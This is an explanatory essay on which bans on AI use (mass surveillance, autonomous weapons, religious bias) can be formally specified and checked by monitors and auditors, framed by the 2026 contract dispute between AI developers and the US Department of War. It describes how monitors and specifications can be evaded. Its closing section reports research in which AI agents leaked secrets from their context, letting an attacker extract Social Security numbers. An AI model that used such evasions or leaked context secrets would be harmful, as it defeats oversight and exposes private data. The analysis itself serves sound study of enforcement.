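# Which Prohibitions on AI Use Can Be Formally Specified and Checked

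## What checking a ban on a use of AI involves

AI developers, governments and customers ban some uses of AI systems in contracts, usage policies and laws. Checking such a ban means finding out whether anyone has broken it, based on what a system has done or can do. Computer scientists can do this with near certainty for some kinds of rule, such as "this program never writes to that file", but only if the rule is stated exactly. Most bans on AI use are instead written in ordinary prose, with words like "mass", "private" and "intentionally".

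### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) under contracts that excluded two uses. In early 2026 the Department insisted on terms allowing "any lawful use", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) named the excluded uses as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, describing the weapons as ones that choose and attack their targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". It did not define mass domestic surveillance, but Amodei was worried that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture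 of anyone's life. On his account this is legal only because the law has not caught up, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would miss it.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February and published part of the wording the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The contract language is narrower. It lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Department's own policy partly determines what the ban covers. Under the surveillance clause, the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information",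 but only "as consistent with these authorities", which are a list of laws, an executive order and Department directives.

On 2 March OpenAI announced two further clauses. Under one, the Department must not let the system be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, so whether a use breaks the ban depends on someone's intent. The other records the Department's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially purchased personal data, the case Amodei had raised. The word "mass" appears in OpenAI's red line but not in the contract language it published.

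OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates, and OpenAI also wrote that this arrangement "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The verification relies partly on classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden". Claiming to verify compliance goes further than promising it, and how much OpenAI can verify depends on what it can see from its side of the connection.

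Outsiders have little information with which to judge the US military's AI agreements. The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the contract records under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the military's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The released documents on Google's and xAI's agreements have no such section. Another document in the release described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that document is a draft and that the final contract lacks the phrase, although a government lawyer had initially confirmed that it was the executed version. Neither had produced the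 final text when The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) appeared on 8 September.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, shutting it out of military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation, and that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2-1, on 25 September. The government said it would appeal against Lin's ruling. Anthropic petitioned the full Washington court on 13 October, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) still treated that petition as undecided on 20 November.

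The clauses at issue limit what a customer does with a finished system, so the evidence for checking them is the record of what the system did when people used it. Other bans apply earlier, to building or training a system. For example, a law might forbid training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. OpenAI's post includes a promise of this kind, that it is not giving the Department models without safety training. No record of the Department's queries could confirm that. The evidence would be in training data, code and data centre logs, and collecting it is a separate subject.

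### Events, traces and specifications

An event is one recorded act, such as a query to a database, a call to a software tool, a transfer of data or an authorization. A trace is the sequence of events in one run of a system. Suppose that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in steps with the help of software tools, works for an analyst in a government office. One short run might leave this log:

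| Event | Time | Who | Act | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | supervisor | authorization | case 114 |
| 2 | 09:04 | agent | query | vehicle-registration table, one number plate |
| 3 | 09:05 | agent | tool call | translation of a letter |
| 4 | 09:09 | agent | query | phone-location table, one phone number |
| 5 | 09:12 | agent | transfer | summary, to the analyst's folder |

Now take a trivial rule: the agent never queries the phone-location table. A specification is a statement of a rule exact enough that every possible record either satisfies it or breaks it. For a trace of events e₁, …, eₙ, the specification of this rule is

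for every i from 1 to n: not (who(eᵢ) = agent and act(eᵢ) = query and table(eᵢ) = phone-location).

Event 4 violates the ban. People who disagree about other questions of privacy policy will still agree on this when they read the log, and the purpose of a specification is to make that agreement possible.

Even a rule this small requires deciding whether an agent has "queried" the phone-location table if it asks for the table and the database refuses. Here, "queried" covers only requests that the database answered, so a refused attempt is not a violation. An office that wanted to punish attempts would need a different rule and a log that also records refused requests.

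### Sound and complete checks

A check takes a trace and either passes or rejects it. It is sound if it never passes a violation, and complete if it never rejects permitted behaviour. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a useless check that rejects every trace is sound and one that passes every trace is complete.

One check for the phone-location rule rejects any trace in which the agent queries a table. It is sound but not complete, because it also rejects a run made up of events 1, 2, 3 and 5, which the rule allows. Another check searches the text of each query for the name of the forbidden table. It is unsound, because it misses queries that use a second name for the same table. A better check uses the database's own list of the tables that each query read. It is both sound and complete for this rule, as long as the list is correct and every query is logged.

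The two errors cause different harms. Anthropic worried about forbidden uses going ahead. In a passage that Defense News quotes, the majority of the Washington appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. An incomplete check can cause such failures if it has the power to stop a use. The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" addresses the same problem, but crudely. A refusal rate counts both correct refusals of forbidden requests and mistaken refusals of permitted ones, so a model could reach a very low rate by refusing nothing, even forbidden requests.

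Classifiers of the kind OpenAI relies on are in general neither sound nor complete. They miss some violations and flag some permitted requests, and even small error rates can overwhelm the people who review the alarms. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are forbidden, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would then face about 1,000 false alarms for some 10 real ones. With enough reviewers, this may still be a good way to find abuse, but it cannot establish that no violation occurred.

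### Before, during and after use

A check can come at three moments, and what it can establish differs at each.

The strongest check before use is a proof that covers every run the system could produce. Such a proof is feasible for the phone-location rule. An administrator removes the agent's permission to read the table, and an engineer proves from the database's access rules that no query by the agent to that table will ever get an answer. The proof concerns the permission system, so it requires no insight into the model. No known method can prove from the billions of numbers inside a large model that it will never try to look up a phone. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as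 it would a piece of hardware. OpenAI's contract also requires testing before deployment for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Testing is weaker than proof because testers try only some runs and must assume that the others resemble them.

During use, a monitor checks events as they happen and can block or report them. A monitor placed between the agent and the database would receive the request at 09:09 and could reject it before the database answered. It has to decide from only the trace so far, usually within a fraction of a second, and it can stop only what passes through it. A monitor that only reports would let event 4 happen and send someone a message. OpenAI's classifiers check during use, as do the staff with security clearances whom OpenAI describes as "in the loop".

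An auditor works after the run is over, with the whole trace available, and can compare many traces, spend weeks on them and ask the analyst what the lookup was for. But by then the phone's location has already been disclosed. An audit of last month's logs also can't prove that next month's runs will comply, though a good record may make people more confident that they will. The remedy OpenAI names for a breach by the government is ending the contract, which depends on monitoring or auditing to detect the breach.

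### Four tests for a ban

Four things determine whether any of these methods can help with a particular ban, and a ban can fail on any one while doing well on the rest.

Checking a ban involves asking whether every word in it has a definite meaning in terms of recorded events, as every word in the phone-location rule does. In OpenAI's clause on "unconstrained monitoring", the parties could perhaps define "monitoring" and "private information" as lists of query types and databases. "U.S. persons" is a legal status that a field in a record could hold, although an analyst who has only a phone number may not know its owner's status. "Unconstrained" matches nothing in a log until someone specifies which constraints count. The reference to outside law is also a problem, because laws change. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, but the published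 wording gives a version date only for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023. Where no mechanism can settle whether a word applies, the drafters can keep it as a human-judged term, meaning that a person decides and the log records the decision as an event.

A clearly worded rule may still have a form that no available method can check. The phone-location rule is about as simple as a rule can be, since a checker can take the events one at a time. The rule "the agent's answer must not depend on the person's religion" is also clear, but no single trace can show a breach, so a checker has to compare two runs in which only the religion differs. The rule "the agent looks up no more than 1,000 people a month" requires a count kept across many runs and a way of telling when two records belong to one person.

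A check also depends on whether the checker can see the relevant events. The log above ends when the summary reaches the analyst's folder, so it would not show the analyst pasting the summary into a spreadsheet of 50,000 other people. A developer that runs its model in its own cloud can record the requests and replies, but not what the customer then does on its own machines. Developers may see much less than that. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

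The last test is whether the formal statement means what the ban means. Suppose the office adopts the phone-location rule as its official version of "no surveillance". The rule's words are definite, its shape is simple, and the database logs every query. An analyst then buys the same location data from a broker and gives it to the agent as a file. Every trace still satisfies the specification, even though the office is tracking people. The rule is also too strict, since it forbids finding a lost hiker by phone at the family's request. No proof can rule out such gaps, because the prose ban is not a mathematical object that a theorem could relate to the specification. People have to look for the gaps by trying cases. OpenAI and the Department closed one such gap in their plain-English agreement by adding language on commercially acquired data two days after OpenAI published the first version.

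## Bans on actions and on their order

The rule against querying the phone-location table forbids the query at all times. Many bans forbid an act only until something else has happened, such as bans on searching before a warrant is issued or striking before a commander approves. A checker can judge either kind of rule from one run at a time, so both are trace properties. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which trace properties a monitor can enforce, and this depends on what the monitor can do when it detects a violation.

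### Safety and liveness

A safety property, in the informal phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is a rule that nothing bad ever happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this exact in 1985. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it contains a point at which the damage is final, so that the trace still breaks the rule whatever events follow. In symbols, with P for the set of traces that satisfy the rule:

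if σ is not in P, then there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, the first i events of σ followed by τ are not in P.

For the phone-location rule, i is the position of the first forbidden query. "No query about a person before a supervisor authorizes the case" is also a safety property, because if someone makes a query at nine without authorization, authorizing the case at noon doesn't undo the violation.

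A liveness property is a rule that no finite trace can violate, because some continuation would always satisfy it. "The office eventually deletes every phone location it looks up" is an example. However long the log runs without a deletion, the next event might be the deletion, so nobody can ever prove a breach from the log. Drafters usually fix such a clause by adding a deadline. "The office deletes every phone location within 30 days" is a safety property, because once the deadline has passed without a deletion, no later event can undo the breach. Every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, so a drafter can in principle separate out the part of a mixed rule whose breach would show up in a finite log.

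### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop a system that is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work like this. He proved that such a monitor can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. The argument goes in three steps:

1. The monitor receives the events of the run in progress and of no other run. It can therefore only apply a test to single traces, and a system complies exactly when every one of its traces passes. This excludes rules that compare several runs, such as a ban on letting a person's religion influence an answer.
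2. The monitor has no information about the future. Take the rule "every lookup has an audit entry", which a log breaks while it holds only a lookup and satisfies once the entry follows. If the monitor waits for the entry, the system may stop first, and the monitor has let a violation through. If it halts the system at the lookup, it blocks a run that would have complied. To be exactly enforceable, a rule must therefore reject every continuation of any trace that it rejects.
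3. The monitor has to act at some moment. If a trace breaks the rule, even an endless trace, then some finite opening stretch of it must already break the rule. Otherwise the moment to halt never comes.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, because step 3 supplies the point i and step 2 makes the damage final.

Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the system and the person is still waiting. If the rule counts the system's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since a halted system takes no more steps. The 30-day deletion rule also depends on real time, so a monitor that halts the agent on day 29 does not get the record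 deleted.

The theorem is about enforcing a rule exactly. A monitor can always enforce a safety property stricter than the rule, but it will then block some permitted runs, which makes it sound but not complete. For example, it could enforce the audit rule by refusing every lookup.

### Stronger monitors and uncontrollable events

Real monitors often do more than halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can make a series of actions appear to have run while holding them back, then release them together once the series complies. Databases handle transactions similarly. The audit rule becomes enforceable if the agent can write the audit entry without the lookup's result, because the monitor can then hold the lookup until the entry arrives.

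Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce every safety property that halting monitors can, and some rules that are not safety properties. The method works for a rule if an endless run complies exactly when the run so far is in compliance at infinitely many points. At each of those points, the monitor can release the actions it has held. The rule "every opened file is eventually closed" does not meet this condition when there are two or more files. A program can close every file it opens and still have another one open at every moment, so the monitor may never reach a point where it can safely release the actions.

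Pretending also has physical limits. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to actually send it, and it can't pretend to fire a missile. The power to insert actions is more useful for the deletion rule, because a monitor that can delete the record itself on day 30 doesn't have to stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a halting monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. It compares two safety properties. The first forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the login. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A clock tick completes the violation, and the monitor can't enforce the rule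 because it can only observe the tick.

Basin and colleagues proved that a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if every violation results from an event the monitor can block, a program can decide which finite traces are still acceptable, and the empty trace complies. Such a monitor can impose a minimum wait but can't guarantee a deadline. They also showed that, for rules a finite-state machine can express, an algorithm can decide whether enforcement is possible and, if it is, build the monitor.

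### No engagement without authorization

Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons suggests a rule about order: no engagement of a target without earlier human authorization of that target. Let authorize(x) be the event in which a person on a commander's list approves an attack on target x, and engage(x) the event in which the system attacks x. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds when, turns the rule into

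for every target x: □ ( engage(x) → ◆ authorize(x) ).

The box means "at every point of the trace", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at this point or an earlier one". Each point holds a single event, so the authorization has to come strictly before the attack. Basin and colleagues use a logic in which the diamond is a special case of an operator S, read "since", and S can deal with approvals that somebody later withdraws:

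for every target x: □ ( engage(x) → ( ¬revoke(x) S authorize(x) ) ).

Under this version, an attack on x is allowed only if x has been authorized and the authorization has not been revoked since. A time limit on S, such as 30 minutes, would make authorizations expire.

For the simpler formula, the monitor of one target, T1, needs only two states:

| State | authorize(T1) | engage(T1) | Any other event |
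|---|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | go to Unlocked | no move: block | stay |
| Unlocked | stay | permit and stay | stay |

Schneider calls such a machine a security automaton. The monitor follows the table as events arrive and stops the system when the table has no transition for an event. For many targets, it runs one copy per target, which amounts to checking each engagement against a list of authorized targets.

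Here are two traces that differ only at event 4:

| Event | Time | Who | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | system | nominate T1 | nominate T1 |
| 2 | 10:00:05 | system | nominate T2 | nominate T2 |
| 3 | 10:03:40 | officer | authorize T1 | authorize T1 |
| 4 | 10:04:10 | system | engage T1 | engage T2 |
| 5 | 10:05:00 | officer | authorize T2 | authorize T2 |

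In the failing trace, the automaton for T2 is still locked at event 4, so a monitor would block the attack. Without a monitor, an auditor would later find the trace shown here. The officer's approval 50 seconds after the attack does not undo the violation.

By the theorem of Basin and colleagues, a monitor that can block engagements can enforce this rule, even if it can only observe authorizations. But some weapons, such as homing missiles, may find their targets after launch, so the launch is the last event that software on the ground can block. The monitor would then need a stricter rule, for instance that the area the missile will search contains only authorized targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" of their finding only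 targets that an operator selected, but a monitor cannot confirm a probability from a single trace.

Who runs a monitor also affects what it can block. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling models they have deployed with the military. A developer under that restriction might still be able to record an unauthorized engagement but not stop it, so the military's own software would have to block it.

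The events must also be defined carefully. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton captures this rule only if its "send" event covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. "Engage" must likewise cover every route to force, such as passing coordinates to an artillery battery that fires without further checks. The phrase "that target" also depends on correct tracking. If tracking software swaps the labels of two trucks between events 3 and 4, the log still passes the check even though the missile hits the wrong truck.

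The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as one. To keep that distinction, authorize would have to apply to a fixed list of members. Otherwise, approving "all tanks of this type" once would permit attacks on tanks that nobody had yet seen.

### Twenty approvals in sixty seconds

Suppose the system nominates 20 targets at once, an officer presses "approve" 20 times in the next minute, and the system then attacks all of them. Each attack has its own earlier authorization, so the sequence satisfies the formula. But the officer had three seconds per target, and nobody can weigh the evidence for a strike and the risk to bystanders in that time.

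A minimum review time is easy to add. Let display(x) be the event in which the officer's screen opens the file on x:

for every target x: □ ( authorize(x) → ◆≥60s display(x) ).

An approval now counts only if the officer opened the file at least 60 seconds earlier. The monitor can enforce this by refusing to register an approval that comes too soon. The officer can evade this rule by opening all 20 files at 10:00:00 and approving all 20 at 10:01:00. To prevent that, the monitor can also reject a sixth approval by the same person within any ten minutes, so that 20 approvals take one officer at least half an hour. A halting monitor can enforce both rules because they only make people wait. It could not enforce a rule that an officer must review every nomination within ten minutes.

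Neither rule ensures that an officer exercises judgement. An officer who looks out of the window for 60 seconds leaves the same log as one who studies the images for that long. Identical logs get the same verdict, so no specification over these events can distinguish the two officers. Recording more events would help somewhat. The unit could demand a written reason for each approval, or plant obviously wrong nominations in exercises and count how many each officer approves. Someone who approves most of the planted errors is not exercising judgement. But the count is evidence about an officer's habits. A person must still decide whether anyone weighed the strike on T1, so "judgement" is a human-judged term in a specification.

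### "Appropriate" in the directive and in Standard 1

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase in its glossary or set a minimum review time. The think tank CNAS (2023), in its annotations to the directive, notes that the Department kept this wording from the previous version and that the wording has been central to the US position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text.

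The phrase governs design, so a weapon that gives its operator the time and information to judge can meet the requirement even if the operator then approves everything without reading it, although another clause requires operators to use "appropriate care". The directive also does not require a person to authorize each target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban these weapons, but requires senior officials to approve most of them. A trace that breaks the formula above could therefore comply with the directive.

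The Department has described its policy differently, maintaining in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But with a weapon that fits the directive's own definition, the operator's only involvement may be to activate it. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract depends partly on Department policy, and a policy of "appropriate levels" leaves open whether any particular strike needs a person's approval. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

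The rules in the directive that could be checked mechanically are mostly about order. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before the military fields it. "No fielding without these three approvals" has the same form as the targeting rule, with a weapon in place of a target. A full specification would need branches for the exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks, and for the waiver that the deputy secretary can grant in urgent cases. Under the directive, weapons should also complete engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Software can enforce these limits if the commander enters them beforehand.

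The directive's text may change. The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* (2026), and it is unclear whether the Department has issued a new version. A Senate committee has endorsed a defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. That would give the phrase more legal force without giving a monitor anything more to check.

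A stricter text from outside government, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, is a model policy for companies that sell AI to governments. A former Google DeepMind employee posted it on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in 2026. Its Standard 1 bars the use of a company's AI in any system that selects and engages targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each engagement decision. It exempts automated defences against incoming weapons.

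Standard 1 applies to use as well as design. Under it, "appropriate" requires an identifiable, legally accountable person to form an independent judgement about the target, the risk to noncombatants and the law of war. The standard also covers the 20 approvals, because a system fails if the speed, volume or complexity of its recommendations "functionally precludes genuine human evaluation", even when a person is nominally in the decision chain.

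A seven-member review body inside the company would decide whether a contract meets the standard. It would weigh factors including the ratio of recommendations to reviewers, the time per decision relative to its complexity, the quality of the information, the design of the interface and the tempo of operations. A program could calculate the ratio, the tempo and the raw time per decision from a log, but it could not determine the complexity of a decision or the quality of the information. Under the framework, the body must apply the factors "contextually rather than as prescriptive thresholds" and may not base a finding on a single metric such as average review time. That average can mislead, since 19 approvals of three seconds each and one of ten minutes average about 33 seconds.

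### Whether to fix the numbers

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that a monitor can apply them before the weapon fires, and a shot cannot be undone. The review body is much slower. It has ten business days to review a contract before signature, and the company must be able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having a reasonable basis to believe that a violation has occurred. This process could stop a pattern of abuse but not the first bad strike.

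Numerical limits are also harder to dispute. The framework's author expected Google's cloud division to push deals through any loophole in the wording, and a list of factors to weigh in context gives a determined negotiator many chances to find one. If a contract sets a minimum of 60 seconds and the log records three, both parties can see the breach. The Washington Examiner opinion article makes a related case in its headline, for hardcoding human control instead of relying on definitions. A minimum time can't make an officer think, but it removes one reason not to, because rushing no longer saves time.

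However, no single number suits every decision. A minute of review may be far too long when a missile is approaching a ship and far too short before a strike on a house where a family may be living. A monitor that required a minute everywhere would block legitimate defence, and an enemy who learned of a cap on approvals could attack with more targets than reviewers were allowed to approve. The number can also become the goal, because officers would learn to press the button at second 61 and commanders could cite the log as proof of careful review. The framework's rule against relying on a single metric addresses this risk.

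These objections are strong against defining human control by a threshold, but much weaker against using a threshold as a floor. If nobody can properly assess a strike on a building in under 30 seconds, a 30-second floor for such strikes blocks no genuine judgement, although it still lets through the officer at the window. Drafters could set different floors for different kinds of target, exempt defence against incoming weapons, as both texts already do in some form, and leave everything above the floor to the review body. Standard 1 leaves room for a contract to add such floors, and its ban on systems too fast for genuine evaluation already assumes that some speed is too fast.

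## Noninterference and bans on influence

A border agency might promise that a traveller's risk flag will never depend on religion. This promise only rules out the influence of one piece of data on another, so the agency can still read files and flag people in any order. Computer scientists call the matching formal requirement noninterference. An early use was to specify computers that hold secrets but also serve people without clearance.

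### The 1982 definition

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) treated a system as a machine shared by several users, each of whom issues commands and sees outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This holds if, for every sequence of commands, everyone in the second group would see the same output with the first group's commands deleted.

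In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Let purge_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands of group G, and let out_u(w) be what user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

for every w and every u in G′: out_u(w) = out_u(purge_G(w)).

A "user" can be a data feed as well as a person. For the border agency, G can be the feed that supplies the religion field, and G′ can be the officer who sees the flag.

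Later work often states the rule for pairs of runs. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives a version in which any two traces with the same unrestricted inputs must have the same outputs for the observer. If a machine's inputs fully determine its outputs, the two definitions are equivalent. Two sequences that differ only in G's commands leave the same remainder after the deletion, so both must give the output of that remainder. Conversely, w and purge_G(w) differ only in G's commands, so the pair version requires them to give the same output. The pair version suits the border agency better, because a file with a different religion is easier to interpret than a file with no religion.

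### Four runs of a screening program

Suppose the agency's program reads two fields and contains one rule:

if ticket = one-way and religion = A, then flag = yes; otherwise flag = no.

It has four possible runs:

| Run | Ticket | Religion | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one-way | A | yes |
| 2 | one-way | B | no |
| 3 | return | A | no |
| 4 | return | B | no |

Run 1 alone doesn't show a breach, because a harmless program that flags every one-way ticket would produce the same log. Runs 2, 3 and 4 could all come from a harmless program that flags nobody. But runs 1 and 2 have the same ticket and different flags, so religion must have affected the flag.

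The same table proves that no rule about single traces can express the ban. Such a rule would have to accept every run of every compliant program. It would have to accept run 1, which the program that flags all one-way tickets produces, and the other three runs, which the program that flags nobody produces. It would then also accept every run of the biased program. Schneider's halting monitors therefore cannot enforce the ban exactly.

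An auditor with a year of logs is better placed, but two real travellers rarely have files that match in everything except religion. The auditor will usually have to create such a pair by copying a file, changing the religion field and running the program on the copy, so the auditor needs access to the program as well as its records.

### Hyperproperties and how to check them

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named rules of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty classifies a whole system as acceptable or unacceptable based on the set of all traces it can produce, rather than judging each trace separately. Hyperproperties can also express requirements unrelated to secrecy, such as "the mean response time over all runs is under one second", where a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

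Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended temporal logic so that one formula can refer to several traces. In their logic, HyperLTL, the ban on using religion becomes

∀π ∀π′: ( ticket_π = ticket_π′ ) → □ ( flag_π = flag_π′ ).

The symbols π and π′ stand for any two traces of the program, and the subscripts show which trace a value comes from. The formula bans the use of religion by omitting it from the list of fields the program may use. Any other field left off the list is banned too. If the program read 40 fields, the left-hand side would have to list all of them except religion, and a drafter who forgot one would ban its use by accident.

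An engineer can check the formula by running two copies of the program side by side. Both copies get the same ticket but may get different religions as input, and a final step compares their flags. The requirement that the flags always match is an ordinary safety property of the combined program, so tools for checking safety properties apply. The screening program has only eight cases (two possible tickets, and two possible religions for each copy), and the check fails when the ticket is one-way and the religions differ.

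Larger programs are much harder to check. Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the size of the program, and they called it impractical for real-world programs. The difficulty also depends on the form of the rule. According to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, formulas that use only "for all" take the least computation to check, and each switch between "for all" and "there exists" adds another exponential. The religion ban uses only "for all", so it is among the easiest to check.

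Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a method that avoids comparing whole runs. The engineer groups together the machine states that look alike to the observer, then proves three facts about single steps:

1. States that look alike give the observer the same output.
2. The same action, taken in two states that look alike, leads to two states that again look alike.
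3. An action by anyone who must not influence the observer leaves the state looking as it did.

By induction, these facts guarantee noninterference for runs of any length. Programmers can also write in a language whose type system guarantees it.

### Named exceptions

Strict noninterference forbids too much. A password checker has to tell a stranger whether a guess was right, and the answer depends on the secret password. If the office with the phone-location table banned the table from influencing anything that leaves the building, it could never tell a rescue team where a lost hiker's phone is.

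One solution is to name the route by which restricted information may get out. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. The message bodies pass through an encryption unit, but the headers go through a bypass because network switches have to read them. The plaintext side may influence the network side only through these two components. The 1982 definition can't express this rule. Checking a device against it means deleting all the plaintext side's actions when judging what reaches the network. That would remove the encrypted messages too, so a device that works as intended would fail.

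Rushby adopted a revised definition that Haigh and Young had proposed in the 1980s. Under this definition, an action on the plaintext side may influence the network only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. The permission is intransitive, meaning that A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly. In the office example, A would be the table, B a supervisor and C the rescue team.

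The rule about routes controls who releases information, but not what they release. For example, a supervisor who forwards the whole table every morning satisfies the rule. Rushby noted that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

Declassification policies can also say what may get out. In HyperLTL, the drafter adds the permitted information to the left-hand side:

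∀π ∀π′: ( public_π = public_π′ and released_π = released_π′ ) → □ ( report_π = report_π′ ).

Here "public" means all the unrestricted inputs, and "released" means the locations the supervisor has approved for release. Two runs with the same public inputs and the same released locations must produce the same reports, so a report can reveal the hiker's location but nothing else from the table. Clarkson and colleagues wrote the password rule this way, treating whether the guess is correct as the released fact.

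Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, follows a line of research that defines such policies by what an observer can know. The observer knows how the program works and can rule out any inputs that do not fit what the program has shown so far. Take a clerk who sees a one-way ticket and knows the biased screening rule. At first both religions are possible, but a flag of "yes" rules out B. With a return ticket, the flag is always "no" and rules out nothing. Under strict noninterference, no output may ever rule anything out. Under a release policy, with K for the set of input histories that the observer considers possible and R for the set that fits the released information, each new output must satisfy

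K after the output ⊇ K before the output ∩ R.

The observer may thus rule out only what the policy allows. The definition deliberately ignores one leak, which is whether the program gets stuck.

Naumann's main example is a survey program that protects people who answer a sensitive question. It publishes the true answer if a first random bit is 1, and otherwise publishes a second random bit. The policy allows the private answer to be released only when the first bit is 1. It does not cover how random the bits are, although the protection depends on this. Similarly, a rule that lets a stranger test up to nine passwords is reasonable for long passwords but gives little protection if only 20 passwords exist. Measuring how many bits of information leak addresses the password problem.

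Researchers have repeatedly made mistakes in these definitions and in proofs about them. According to Rushby, Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of indirect routes was incorrect, and so was Haigh and Young's theorem for verifying them. A 2018 paper that Naumann co-authored had a serious flaw in its main proof. In a later paper, Naumann used an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to write a corrected proof that the proof checker Rocq could verify, and the work uncovered further errors in the correction sketched in 2018.

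### Language models

Suppose the agency replaces its program with a language model that reads the whole file and writes "flag" or "no flag". The model computes each piece of its output from all the text in its context, meaning its instructions, the file and whatever it has written so far. In general, any of this text can affect the output. An instruction to ignore the religion field adds text to the context without removing the field. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that a model told which text to trust still computes its next word from the trusted and untrusted text together.

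In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models refused to reveal a secret in their context, but the secret still influenced their answers to other questions. The researchers trained an attacker that used such answers to extract full Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They concluded that training and output filters were not enough, and that guarantees on how the model generates text might be necessary.

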